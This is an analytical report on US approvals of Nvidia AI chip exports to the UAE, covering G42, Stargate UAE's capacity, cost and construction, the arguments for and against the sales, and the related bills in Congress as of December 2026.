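One GPU per GB300 is still the more likely meaning, because G42 did not have to fill the site with chips from a single approval. Under the May 2025 framework it was reportedly due 100,000 chips a year, almost exactly the number that 200 megawatts can power. Since July 2026 it has also been able to import chips without a licence. So the November approval probably covered enough chips to start the first phase but not to fill it. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated with the Commerce Department for G42, told Semafor that the campus would need "a lot more" chips.

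### Cooling, cost and the larger plans

Epoch AI measures data centres by IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware. A site also needs power for cooling and other equipment, for which *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* normally adds about 20 per cent at the peak for the biggest cloud companies and 40 per cent for other operators. Abu Dhabi's heat makes cooling harder, so the higher figure may be closer for Stargate UAE.

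Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, or $38 million per megawatt. The table applies that rate to each quantity and treats all the chips as GB300s.

| Quantity | GPUs | Racks | Rack power | With cooling and other overhead | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rack | 72 | 1 | 0.14 MW | 0.17–0.20 MW | $5 million |
| G42's approval, one GPU per GB300 | 35,000 | 486 | 68 MW | 82–95 MW | $2.6 billion |
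| G42's approval, two GPUs per GB300 | 70,000 | 972 | 136 MW | 163–191 MW | $5.2 billion |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE | 100,000 | 1,400 | 200 MW | 240–280 MW | $7.6 billion |
| Framework's reported yearly limit | 500,000 | 6,900 | 970 MW | 1,170–1,360 MW | $37 billion |
| Full 5 GW campus | 2.6 million | 36,000 | 5,000 MW | 6,000–7,000 MW | $190 billion |

An expansion in Texas suggests that these ratios are about right. On 1 November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded another 100,800 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, along with 206 megawatts of IT power and $7.8 billion of capital cost. The expansion is almost the same size as the first stage planned in Abu Dhabi.

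The cost estimates are less certain than the chip counts. Reuters gives $30 billion for the whole 1-gigawatt cluster, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. At the lower rate, the full campus would cost about $150 billion.

The limit of 500,000 chips a year would be enough to fill a cluster the size of Stargate UAE annually, or the full campus in about five years. If the campus's 5 gigawatts include cooling, it would hold fewer GPUs, perhaps 1.8 million. The partners would probably install newer chips in the later stages. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to grow from 253,000 H100 equivalents at 200 megawatts to just over 2 million at 1 gigawatt, which is eight times the computing power for five times the electricity.

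### Compared with American and Chinese clusters

Stargate UAE's first stage would be large by the standards of early 2025 but much smaller than the leading American sites of late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest AI data centre had 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 that June. A cluster of 253,000 would have been the largest for part of the time between those dates. The size of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

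The table compares the UAE's actual and planned capacity with Epoch AI's estimates for data centres running in November 2026. The row for G42's approval uses the rack power and chip conversion above.

| Data centre | IT power | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
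| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| Wuhu, eastern China (Huawei) | 197 MW | 53,000 |
| G42's approved 35,000 GPUs | 68 MW | 88,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first stage (planned) | 200 MW | 253,000 |
| Stargate UAE, complete (projected for January 2028) | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 |

Colossus 2 has almost six times the computing power planned for Stargate UAE's first stage. The completed Stargate UAE would exceed today's Colossus 2, but American companies are also expanding. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin site will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, more than twice the power of the completed Stargate UAE. The full 5-gigawatt campus would be larger than any site Epoch AI tracks, and equal to about a third of the current combined IT power of the 99 data centres in its database.

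One American approval let G42, an Emirati company, buy roughly as much computing power as Huawei has at Horinger. Cottier and Bye describe Horinger as probably one of China's largest AI data centres, though they think another site in Inner Mongolia, VNET's Bayin Ulanqab, may match or slightly exceed it. Their 90 per cent range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so G42's allowance could be more than twice Horinger's computing power or well below it.

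Stargate UAE's first stage would have about three times Horinger's computing power on only slightly more electricity. The difference comes from the chips. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, at 0.76 H100s, less than a third of a Blackwell Ultra. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have fourteen times as many by then.

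### Construction of Stargate UAE up to December 2026

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. A satellite image from 16 November 2025 shows both partly built, with no clear sign that work had started on others. Epoch AI has no later high-resolution image of the site. Al Eqtisadiah reported that construction continued through the Iran war, after the state-backed companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting.

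The target date for the first 200 megawatts has slipped. UAE Preferred had given the third quarter of 2026, but in June TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the end of the year. The capacity was still not live on 17 November, when a company press release on IT Business Net described it as "supposed to be live this year".

Epoch AI's page on the site, updated on 23 November, still lists current IT power as zero. It gives 1 December as the estimated start date for the two buildings, but Epoch AI projected this from the old image and from the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. None of the partners appears to have announced by early December that the 200 megawatts were running. They probably were not, though engineers may already have been testing some of the racks.

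If the first stage opens around the end of 2026, it will have taken about eighteen months. Colossus 2 reached a similar size in about eight months, but SpaceX's AI business started with an existing building. Huawei took twenty months from clearing land at Horinger to operating its first building there, which had only 42 megawatts of IT power. The Abu Dhabi schedule is slower than that of the fastest American project but not unusual.

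The UAE Embassy's website gives a 2026 target of 500 megawatts of the wider campus, while the partners, Reuters and Epoch AI all give 200 megawatts. The embassy does not explain its figure, which might include capacity at other sites or reflect a goal that the builders have not announced.

A forecast of 500 megawatts for the Abu Dhabi site is not credible. Epoch AI assumes that each building there supports 100 megawatts and takes about eighteen months to build. The site would have needed three more buildings, and none was clearly under construction in November 2025. Using all 500 megawatts would also take about 257,000 GPUs, more than seven times the number that the US government approved for G42 that month.

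The remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE will probably take until at least late 2027. Epoch AI's optimistic case assumes that work on eight more buildings starts together in December 2025 and finishes by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's central estimate for completion is January 2028, because builders usually stagger such work.

Electricity could also limit the pace. The website Aigazine, citing the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the site will have four gas turbines of 340 megawatts each. Gas turbines lose output in hot weather, so the four should supply about 1 gigawatt in the desert instead of their nominal 1.36. That is plenty for the first stage, even with cooling. But if the completed cluster needs 1 gigawatt for its computers alone, cooling and other overhead would raise its peak demand to between 1.2 and 1.4 gigawatts, more than the turbines could supply on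 hot days. South Korea has agreed to help build a power grid for the project, according to Semafor, and a grid connection could supply the rest.

The 5-gigawatt campus would need far more power, which the plan is to supply with a combination of nuclear, solar and gas. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, so the actual share might be lower. After the Iranian attacks, the UAE is considering spreading the later stages of the campus around the country.

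## The case for selling the chips to the UAE

Supporters of the sales assume that the UAE will build large AI data centres whoever supplies the hardware. They argue that the United States should be the supplier so that it can spread its technology, keep the Chinese company Huawei out and attract Emirati money and energy. The Trump administration, the Emirati government and the American companies all make this case, but each relies on different premises.

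### Spreading American technology

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) described the May 2025 framework as "extending the American tech stack to an important strategic partner". The stack is the chain of products behind an AI service, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications. The argument is that a country that builds on American chips will train its engineers on American tools and find it easier to buy the rest of the stack from American companies.

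David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued in 2025 that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, made the same argument about friendly countries in general. Combs reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Nvidia and Microsoft had already used this argument to lobby against the Biden administration's export rules. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the UAE was "an incredibly important partner" and cited its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion. He also said that the country had worked to address American concerns about its dealings with China.

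Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, extended the argument beyond the UAE in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026). Soliman described a "compute marathon" led by the country with the most computing power, and argued that the United States should therefore add capacity through its partners. American companies could then use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa who might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers.

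### Whether Huawei was a real alternative

The warning about China depends on whether Huawei could have supplied comparable chips in large numbers. In June 2025, a month after the framework, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them in China. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, Huawei would need about 115,000 Ascend 910C chips, more than half of Kessler's figure for the year, to match the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42. To match the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the reported framework, it would have needed more than 1.6 million a year.

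Some industry estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher than Kessler's, but Chinese companies were short of chips and would have taken most of the supply. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered potential customers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand of its older chips. If Washington had blocked the sale, the UAE would probably have had less computing power, or rented more of it from American companies. It could not have built Stargate UAE nearly as quickly with Huawei hardware.

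A more cautious version of the argument is that Huawei may have chips to spare in a few years, and might then struggle to win over customers who have built everything around Nvidia. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so moving to another maker's chips takes work. But G42 also holds licences for hardware from AMD and Cerebras, which use different software. If it can work with all three, it could probably learn to use Huawei's chips too.

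Buying American chips also doesn't guarantee that the buyer will use the rest of the American stack, since anyone with enough Nvidia GPUs can run Chinese models that are free to download. The argument is therefore stronger for Stargate UAE, where OpenAI would use the chips for its own models, than for chips that an Emirati company buys to use as it likes.

### An economy after oil

The Emirati government sees the chips as part of a plan to earn income from sources other than oil. Ambassador Al Otaiba said in May 2026 that less than a quarter of the country's GDP was "now tied to energy", and presented AI as the basis of the next era. Data centres would let the UAE turn its gas, sunlight and capital into a service it can sell abroad. The UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* describes the country as a gateway to markets worth $8 trillion in the Middle East, Africa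 and South Asia.

The GDP figure makes the country look less dependent on oil than it is. Much of the savings Abu Dhabi is now investing came from oil, and Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* noted that leaving OPEC, the oil producers' group, would let the UAE sell more oil and reinvest the proceeds, including in the United States. For now, the UAE still needs oil money to build an economy that doesn't depend on oil. It also needs enough foreign customers to use the data centres' capacity, so the number of people within reach matters.

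### Half the world's population

In his speech, Al Otaiba said that American technology in Abu Dhabi could serve "roughly half the world's population". The claim dates back to the campus's launch in May 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce promised "latency-friendly services" to the nearly half of humanity living within 3,200 kilometres (2,000 miles) of the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave the same radius and put the figure at "up to half the world's population".

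Latency is the delay between a user's request and the start of the response. Part of it is travel time. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal needs at least 32 milliseconds to go 3,200 kilometres and back. Cables take detours, which add to the delay.

The population figure is wrong. *Valeriepieris Circles for Spatial Data Analysis* (2023) found that the smallest circle containing half the world's people has a radius of about 3,300 kilometres and is centred in Yunnan, in southern China. No circle with a radius of 3,200 kilometres can therefore contain half the world's people. One around Abu Dhabi takes in Pakistan, most of India, the Middle East, Central Asia and part of north-east Africa, but misses almost all of China and South-East Asia. Even with all of India included, that comes to about 2.5 billion people, or roughly 30 per cent of the world.

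Without the radius, the ambassador's claim is true but not very informative. Jakarta is about 6,600 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip takes at least 66 milliseconds. A chatbot often needs several hundred milliseconds to produce its first word, so few users would notice the delay. For the same reason, a data centre in Virginia can serve most of the world, including the Gulf. Being nearby matters more for live conversation or controlling machines, but more than half the people in the circle live in India, where American companies are building data centres too. Cheap energy and available capital are better reasons to build in Abu Dhabi than its location.

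### What the suppliers stand to gain

Nvidia has the simplest interest in the deal because it sells the chips. It would receive much of the estimated $2.6 billion cost of a data centre for G42's 35,000 GB300s.

Some of those sales have already happened. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises*, a review of the year since President Trump's visit, reports that G42 has received its "first few shipments of a significant number of GB300s". The council, which promotes trade between the two countries, did not say how many chips were shipped. This is the clearest public statement that G42 received GB300s, and it makes it even more likely that the batch Al Otaiba announced went to G42.

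OpenAI would get a very large cluster that another company builds. It also gets an investor in its American data centres and a national customer, since its agreement with the UAE covers ChatGPT access across the country. In November 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Oracle plans a group of linked data centres in the UAE that it expects to be its largest outside the United States, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council. Microsoft's $15.2 billion programme in the country runs from 2023 to 2029.

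These plans are good evidence that the companies expect customers. Whether the United States gains as much depends partly on supply. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, sending a rack to Abu Dhabi may make an American buyer wait, while Nvidia earns about the same from either sale. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that licence-free access would not compromise efforts to build digital infrastructure in the United States, but gave no supporting figures.

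Ambassador Al Otaiba (2026) also pointed to trade when he welcomed the July 2026 rule in *UAE Welcomes US Decision to Advance Export Control Designation*. He cited a US trade surplus of $23.8 billion with the UAE, the fourth largest the United States has with any country. But the surplus was already $19.5 billion in 2024, before Washington had approved any chips for G42. Chip sales may not add much to it, because a rack shipped straight from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi is not a US goods export, even though Nvidia earns the profit.

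### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025, two months before the framework, the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years for AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy, quantum computing, biotechnology and manufacturing. Spread evenly, that is $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP of roughly $550 billion. The government could not pay this from ordinary income, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds are among the largest in the world, and they can borrow, bring in partners and sell other assets.

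The sum is also large by American standards. Foreign investors spent $232.2 billion on acquiring, establishing or expanding American businesses in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States* (2026). The Emirati pledge would equal 60 per cent of that every year. The comparison is only a guide to scale, though, because the pledge covers "investments and procurement", as Semafor put it, so an Emirati airline can help to fulfil it by buying American aircraft.

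A similar problem affects the trillion dollars that the UAE says it has already invested. BIS repeated this figure in the July rule as "foreign direct investment", which normally means owning at least a tenth of a business. The US government's own statistics show that this cannot be right. Japan, the largest direct investor by country of the foreign parent, held $776.3 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the White House had put the Emirati total at $35 billion in 2023. The trillion probably includes shares, bonds and property held by sovereign funds, and on that basis it may well be true. But the figure is too round to measure progress. Al Otaiba used it in May 2026, and Emirati officials were still using it that November, according to *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

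### What the UAE can be shown to have spent

Emirati officials say they are ahead of schedule. In June 2026, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who negotiated the economic framework for the UAE, reviewed a progress report with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to UAE Preferred's *UAE Investments Deliver Across Key US Sectors* (2026), the report put the country "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", but neither government appears to have published the report or the targets. In an October letter to the Business Council, Al Otaiba put Emirati spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that the letter listed projects without showing how they added up to that amount.

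The Business Council counted more than $100 billion of investments, purchases and other deals in the first year in its own review. It did not say which deals it included or what value it gave each one, and the largest items on its list show why such totals are hard to interpret.

| Deal | Announced value | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing orders by Etihad, Emirates and Flydubai | $65.5 billion | Purchases of aircraft |
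| Oil and gas partnership with ExxonMobil, Occidental and EOG | $60 billion | Production in the UAE |
| Borouge International | $60 billion | A whole plastics company, partly owned by Austria's OMV |
| Aligned Data Centers | $40 billion | A whole company, bought by a group that includes MGX |
| Waymo funding round | $16 billion | Money from all investors, including Mubadala Capital |
| Aluminium smelter in Oklahoma | $4 billion | A planned Emirati project in the United States |
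| Traverse Midstream, a pipeline company | $2.25 billion | An Emirati purchase of an existing American business |

Only the last two values, which total $6.25 billion, are for U.S. projects or purchases that the list attributes to an Emirati company alone. Actual Emirati investment is certainly much higher, since many deals have no published price and the UAE paid part of the cost of others. But airlines pay for most of an aircraft when they receive it, often years after ordering, and the smelter was still at the planning stage in June. The public evidence by late 2026 therefore indicates that there were many genuine deals, but it doesn't establish how much money was spent.

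Even the announced deals may be behind a steady pace, which would require $140 billion in the first year. Al Mubarak could still be right about the targets if the two governments set them low at the start or count deals more generously than the council does. Energy is meant to provide much of the later growth. The council says the UAE plans to raise its American energy investments from $85 billion to about $440 billion by 2035, an increase equal to a quarter of the pledge. Next June, the Bureau of Economic Analysis will publish its first figures on new foreign investment in 2026, which should provide a more independent check.

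### Matching investment in American data centres

The framework also commits the UAE, in the White House's words, to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This answers the worry that AI infrastructure will move abroad. The UAE reaffirmed the commitment in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), but the bureau did not say how much the country had invested.

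How hard the promise is to keep depends on whether Washington counts the whole of a data centre in which the UAE holds a minority stake, or only the Emirati share. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, by the policy analyst Hannan Hussain (New Lines Institute, 2026), reports that MGX planned to put about $7 billion into OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States. At $38 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 184 megawatts, close to the 200 planned for the first stage of Stargate UAE. If whole data centres count, the UAE has already matched that stage several times over. Matching the full 5-gigawatt campus would take about $190 billion if only the Emirati share counts.

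Hussain argues that the United States needs this money because American technology companies cannot comfortably finance the expansion alone, and cites a McKinsey estimate that the world will spend $6.7 trillion on data centres by 2030. The need is real, but MGX's $7 billion is about a thousandth of that sum, and other investors also want to own American data centres. The link between Emirati investment and chip exports is weaker still. MGX had joined Stargate by January 2025, ten months before Washington approved any chips for G42, so Emirati investors evidently saw reasons to put money into American AI before they had the chips. They may also have hoped that investing would help them get the chips.

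### Energy

Electricity is a stronger part of the case. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Once finished, a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi could provide 5 gigawatts for American companies and others.

This helps only if the UAE can provide the power sooner than American sites can. It has not yet done so. The first stage in Abu Dhabi is taking more than twice as long as SpaceX needed for similar capacity in Tennessee. Abu Dhabi's advantage is more likely to appear in the later stages, when developers need several gigawatts in one place and American grids may be unable to connect them quickly.

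## The case against selling them

Critics of the sales object mainly to how many chips Washington has offered and how few conditions it now attaches. Few want to keep every American chip out of the UAE. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked in May 2025 for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, 2025). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2024 that Washington had to strike a careful balance in the Gulf.

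The best-known objection in Congress is that the chips could help China. Chinese companies could obtain them through intermediaries in the UAE or rent them remotely. Either way, American hardware would train models for China despite the export controls, and the Chinese military could benefit. Critics add that the UAE does a lot of business with China and that Washington cannot easily check whether the UAE keeps its promises.

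Their other objections would stand even if no chip ever reached China.

### Computing power on foreign soil

Some critics see very large AI clusters as strategic assets and object to putting them outside American jurisdiction. A government can protect a data centre on its own territory, inspect it or, in an emergency, take it over, but abroad it needs the host's permission. In a crisis the UAE could cut the power, control who enters the building or keep the hardware, and no American court could stop it.

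The models could also be stolen. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy of the weights there. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, lists 38 ways to steal weights, some of which rely on physical access to the machines. A host government can get that access more easily than almost anyone else.

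G42's November 2025 allowance is too small to worry most of these critics, but the longer-term plans are much bigger. Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42 alone could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the May 2025 framework. At the top of that range, an Emirati company would own as much computing power as Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, had in November 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited G42 to about a quarter as much. The Trump administration has also not replaced that rule's limit on the share of their computing power that American cloud companies could put in any one country like the UAE.

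Supporters reply that American companies would own four-fifths of the chips under the framework, and that US export law still applies to a chip after delivery. They also argue that the UAE would gain little from seizing the chips, which would be outdated within a few years, and would lose its supply of newer ones.

This is a good answer to the fear of outright seizure. Abu Dhabi's history with oil partly supports it. In the 1970s the government took 60 per cent of the concessions that Western companies had been running, but kept the companies as partners. The answer is weaker for a short crisis, in which the UAE could gain a say over American computing power just by threatening delays. This would matter more if American companies put more of their capacity there.

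### What Washington gives up with the licence

A licence requirement lets BIS refuse a shipment, delay it, reduce it or add conditions. Because the buyer will need more licences later, it has a reason to behave well. Critics say the July 2026 rule gave up much of this leverage.

The leverage had worked before. Under President Biden, G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly held out for the promised Emirati investments. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the July rule would spare exporters about 50 licence applications a year, for all kinds of goods, and save them $950 in paperwork. A critic could object that the government would lose the chance to ask who will use the goods in each of those cases.

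The expiry date partly addresses this objection. G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Even if G42 has all of the roughly 100,000 GPUs needed for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE by then, it would have less than 4 per cent of the 2.6 million that the full campus could hold. G42 would therefore have a strong reason to want its status renewed.

But the expiry is a cruder tool than a licence because Washington makes one decision about all of G42's future imports, whereas a licence let it decide on each shipment. BIS also linked renewal to whether the two firms become American, and did not mention how well they protect their chips. The deadline doesn't apply to Emirati government agencies or to the eight American companies on the list, which could keep installing chips at the campus if G42 lost its status.

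Washington has kept most of its power to stop future shipments to G42 but has given up much of its ability to attach conditions to them. Supporters can point out that BIS may change the rule at any time without public notice or comment. They also argue that a partner forced to ask permission for every shipment will eventually look for another supplier. Both points are fair, but publicly taking a privilege away from an ally is much harder than quietly delaying an application.

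Some researchers have looked for ways to keep control of chips after delivery. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip would do a fixed amount of work and then stop until it received a new digital permit. Nvidia has publicly opposed building remote "kill switches" into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

### Chips that American buyers wait for

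Critics also say that exports make American buyers wait longer for chips. A group of Senate Democrats made this point in May 2025, when they complained that the Gulf deals put the region ahead of America.

There was good evidence of a chip shortage in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, and in January its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that customers saw TSMC's output as the bottleneck in building AI data centres. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in every advanced GPU, was also scarce. Micron, one of three major producers, had sold its entire 2026 supply by the end of 2025.

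Other evidence points to a shortage of electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company risked having chips in storage that it could not plug in. If American data centres lack power, sending a chip to Abu Dhabi may not deprive American users of anything, because the chip would otherwise have sat idle. But every export makes another buyer wait if those data centres have power and too few chips. Both shortages can exist at once in different places, so the effect of exporting a rack depends on which buyer would have received it instead.

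G42's 35,000 GPUs are about a third of the number that Epoch AI recorded in a single expansion of OpenAI's Texas site in November 2026, so exporting them would hardly slow the American buildout. The framework's reported limit of 500,000 chips a year equals about five such expansions. That is enough to affect the buildout, although 400,000 of those chips would go to American companies. These companies are choosing to build in the UAE, so the exports don't make them wait for chips, but their smaller American competitors might have to.

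Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Most critics would agree, but nothing in the July rule requires this for sales to the UAE. The rule gives American buyers no priority and does not make exporters show that supply is sufficient. BIS gave an assurance that the American buildout would not suffer. That may well be right for the quantities shipped so far, but BIS has not shown that it would hold for the whole campus.

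### Surveillance and military power

The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave it 18 out of 100 in 2025. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some US officials had questioned whether it was wise to send advanced AI to Gulf states with poor human-rights records.

Critics worry that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance. Security services can intercept far more messages than their staff can read, but language models can translate, search and summarise them in bulk. GB300 racks are well suited to this kind of inference work.

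The UAE's record gives this worry some basis. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and journalists, and in 2021 three of them agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges. The New York Times reported in December 2019 that American officials believed the Emirati messaging app ToTok was a spying tool, which its makers denied. The Associated Press found that G42 was the registered shareholder of the company behind the app. United Nations experts said in 2024 that there were credible allegations that the UAE had armed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies this.

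The July rule made the objection more pressing, because its exemption for Emirati government agencies covers the armed forces, does not exclude the police or intelligence services, and has no expiry date. These agencies can now also receive many goods that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes police equipment such as fingerprint analysers.

Supporters see a stronger Emirati military as a benefit. The Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS argued in the Federal Register that better-equipped Emirati forces would help advance American interests in the region. Both sides think the rule adds to the UAE's military power, but they disagree about whether Washington should want that.

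The critics have a stronger case about oversight than about surveillance itself. Since 2020 BIS has considered human rights when it reviews most export licence applications, and an Emirati agency that needs no licence avoids that review. Refusing the chips would do little to stop the face recognition and phone hacking the UAE is known to have used, because neither needs a GB300 and the country already had thousands of older Nvidia GPUs. It might do more to limit the reading of messages in bulk.

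### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers have tried to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the act often includes measures that might fail alone. The earlier example of a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs bound for Core42 in Abu Dhabi illustrates what the bills would change.

**The AI Overwatch Act** would probably not affect the rack. The Senate version, by the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to "countries of concern" for 18 months, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not undermine American supply, take up manufacturing capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. The bill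 would also prohibit blanket approvals.

These provisions address several of the critics' complaints about the UAE, but they apply to other countries, which Banks describes as foreign adversaries, above all China. If the UAE counted as a country of concern, the list that lets Core42 import chips without a licence would almost certainly be unlawful, because it is a blanket approval. But Congress is very unlikely to put the UAE, an official defence partner, in that category.

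The Chip Security Act could affect the rack directly. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced a version in May 2025 that would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported to any country. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere it should not be. The requirement depends on the type of chip, so it could cover racks that no longer need a licence. Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) for building security functions into chips.

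For the UAE, such a law would restore some of the monitoring that BIS could previously impose through licence conditions. It would show whether Core42's rack was still in Abu Dhabi, but not who was using it or for what, so it would do little about remote access or surveillance.

**The MATCH Act** would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China. It would not affect the shipment of the rack to Core42. Over several years, though, it could limit how many chips Huawei makes, and so weaken the argument that the UAE would buy Chinese hardware if Washington refused to sell.

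None of the three bills would bring back the licence requirement for G42 or limit how many chips it may import. They mainly concern China, and even if all of them passed, they would not address the objections about jurisdiction and supply in the UAE.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's draft of the NDAA in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected to a move that month to include all three measures. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by mid-October.

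The push gained strength in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid questions about national security. Hancock wrote that the turmoil gave lawmakers "fresh ammunition". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass the bills, and Moolenaar called for chip controls in the NDAA. But Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for a bill without such additions, to avoid harming the chip industry.

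*‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. While Huang was out, Winter-Levy told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer new deals. The prediction about compliance seems to be holding even with Huang back. In the December testimony, Huang said Nvidia had created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee to oversee national security and export controls.

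Huang's return did not slow the bills. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on the day of the testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators were expected to release the combined bill within days.

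The bills were close to passing in early December, but a similar measure had failed at this stage a year earlier. The Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have put American buyers ahead of those in China and other adversary countries, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill.

The Banking Committee also wants to question Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department wrote the July rule. It has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Senators could use that session to ask why G42 no longer needs a licence.

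## Whether the safeguards can keep the chips from China

Few of the chips Ambassador Al Otaiba announced in May 2026 are likely to end up in China. GB300 racks are heavy and easy to count, and G42, the probable owner, would risk losing access to far more chips if it let them be diverted. Outsiders can be less sure who uses the chips remotely, because the monitoring system meant to show this was still a pilot, according to the latest public accounts.

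Chinese companies could benefit from the chips in three ways. Someone could ship the hardware to China, which export officials call diversion. A Chinese company could rent the chips remotely while they stay in Abu Dhabi. Or someone could steal the weights of a model that runs on them, along with the know-how to run it. These risks need different safeguards, because guards at the data center can stop someone from removing the chips but not from using them remotely.

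| Risk | Main safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chips | Physical security, inspections, location checks | An owner who takes part can deceive inspectors |
| A Chinese company rents them | Customer screening, usage records, the November 2026 rule | Customers can hide who owns them, and small rentals need no licence |
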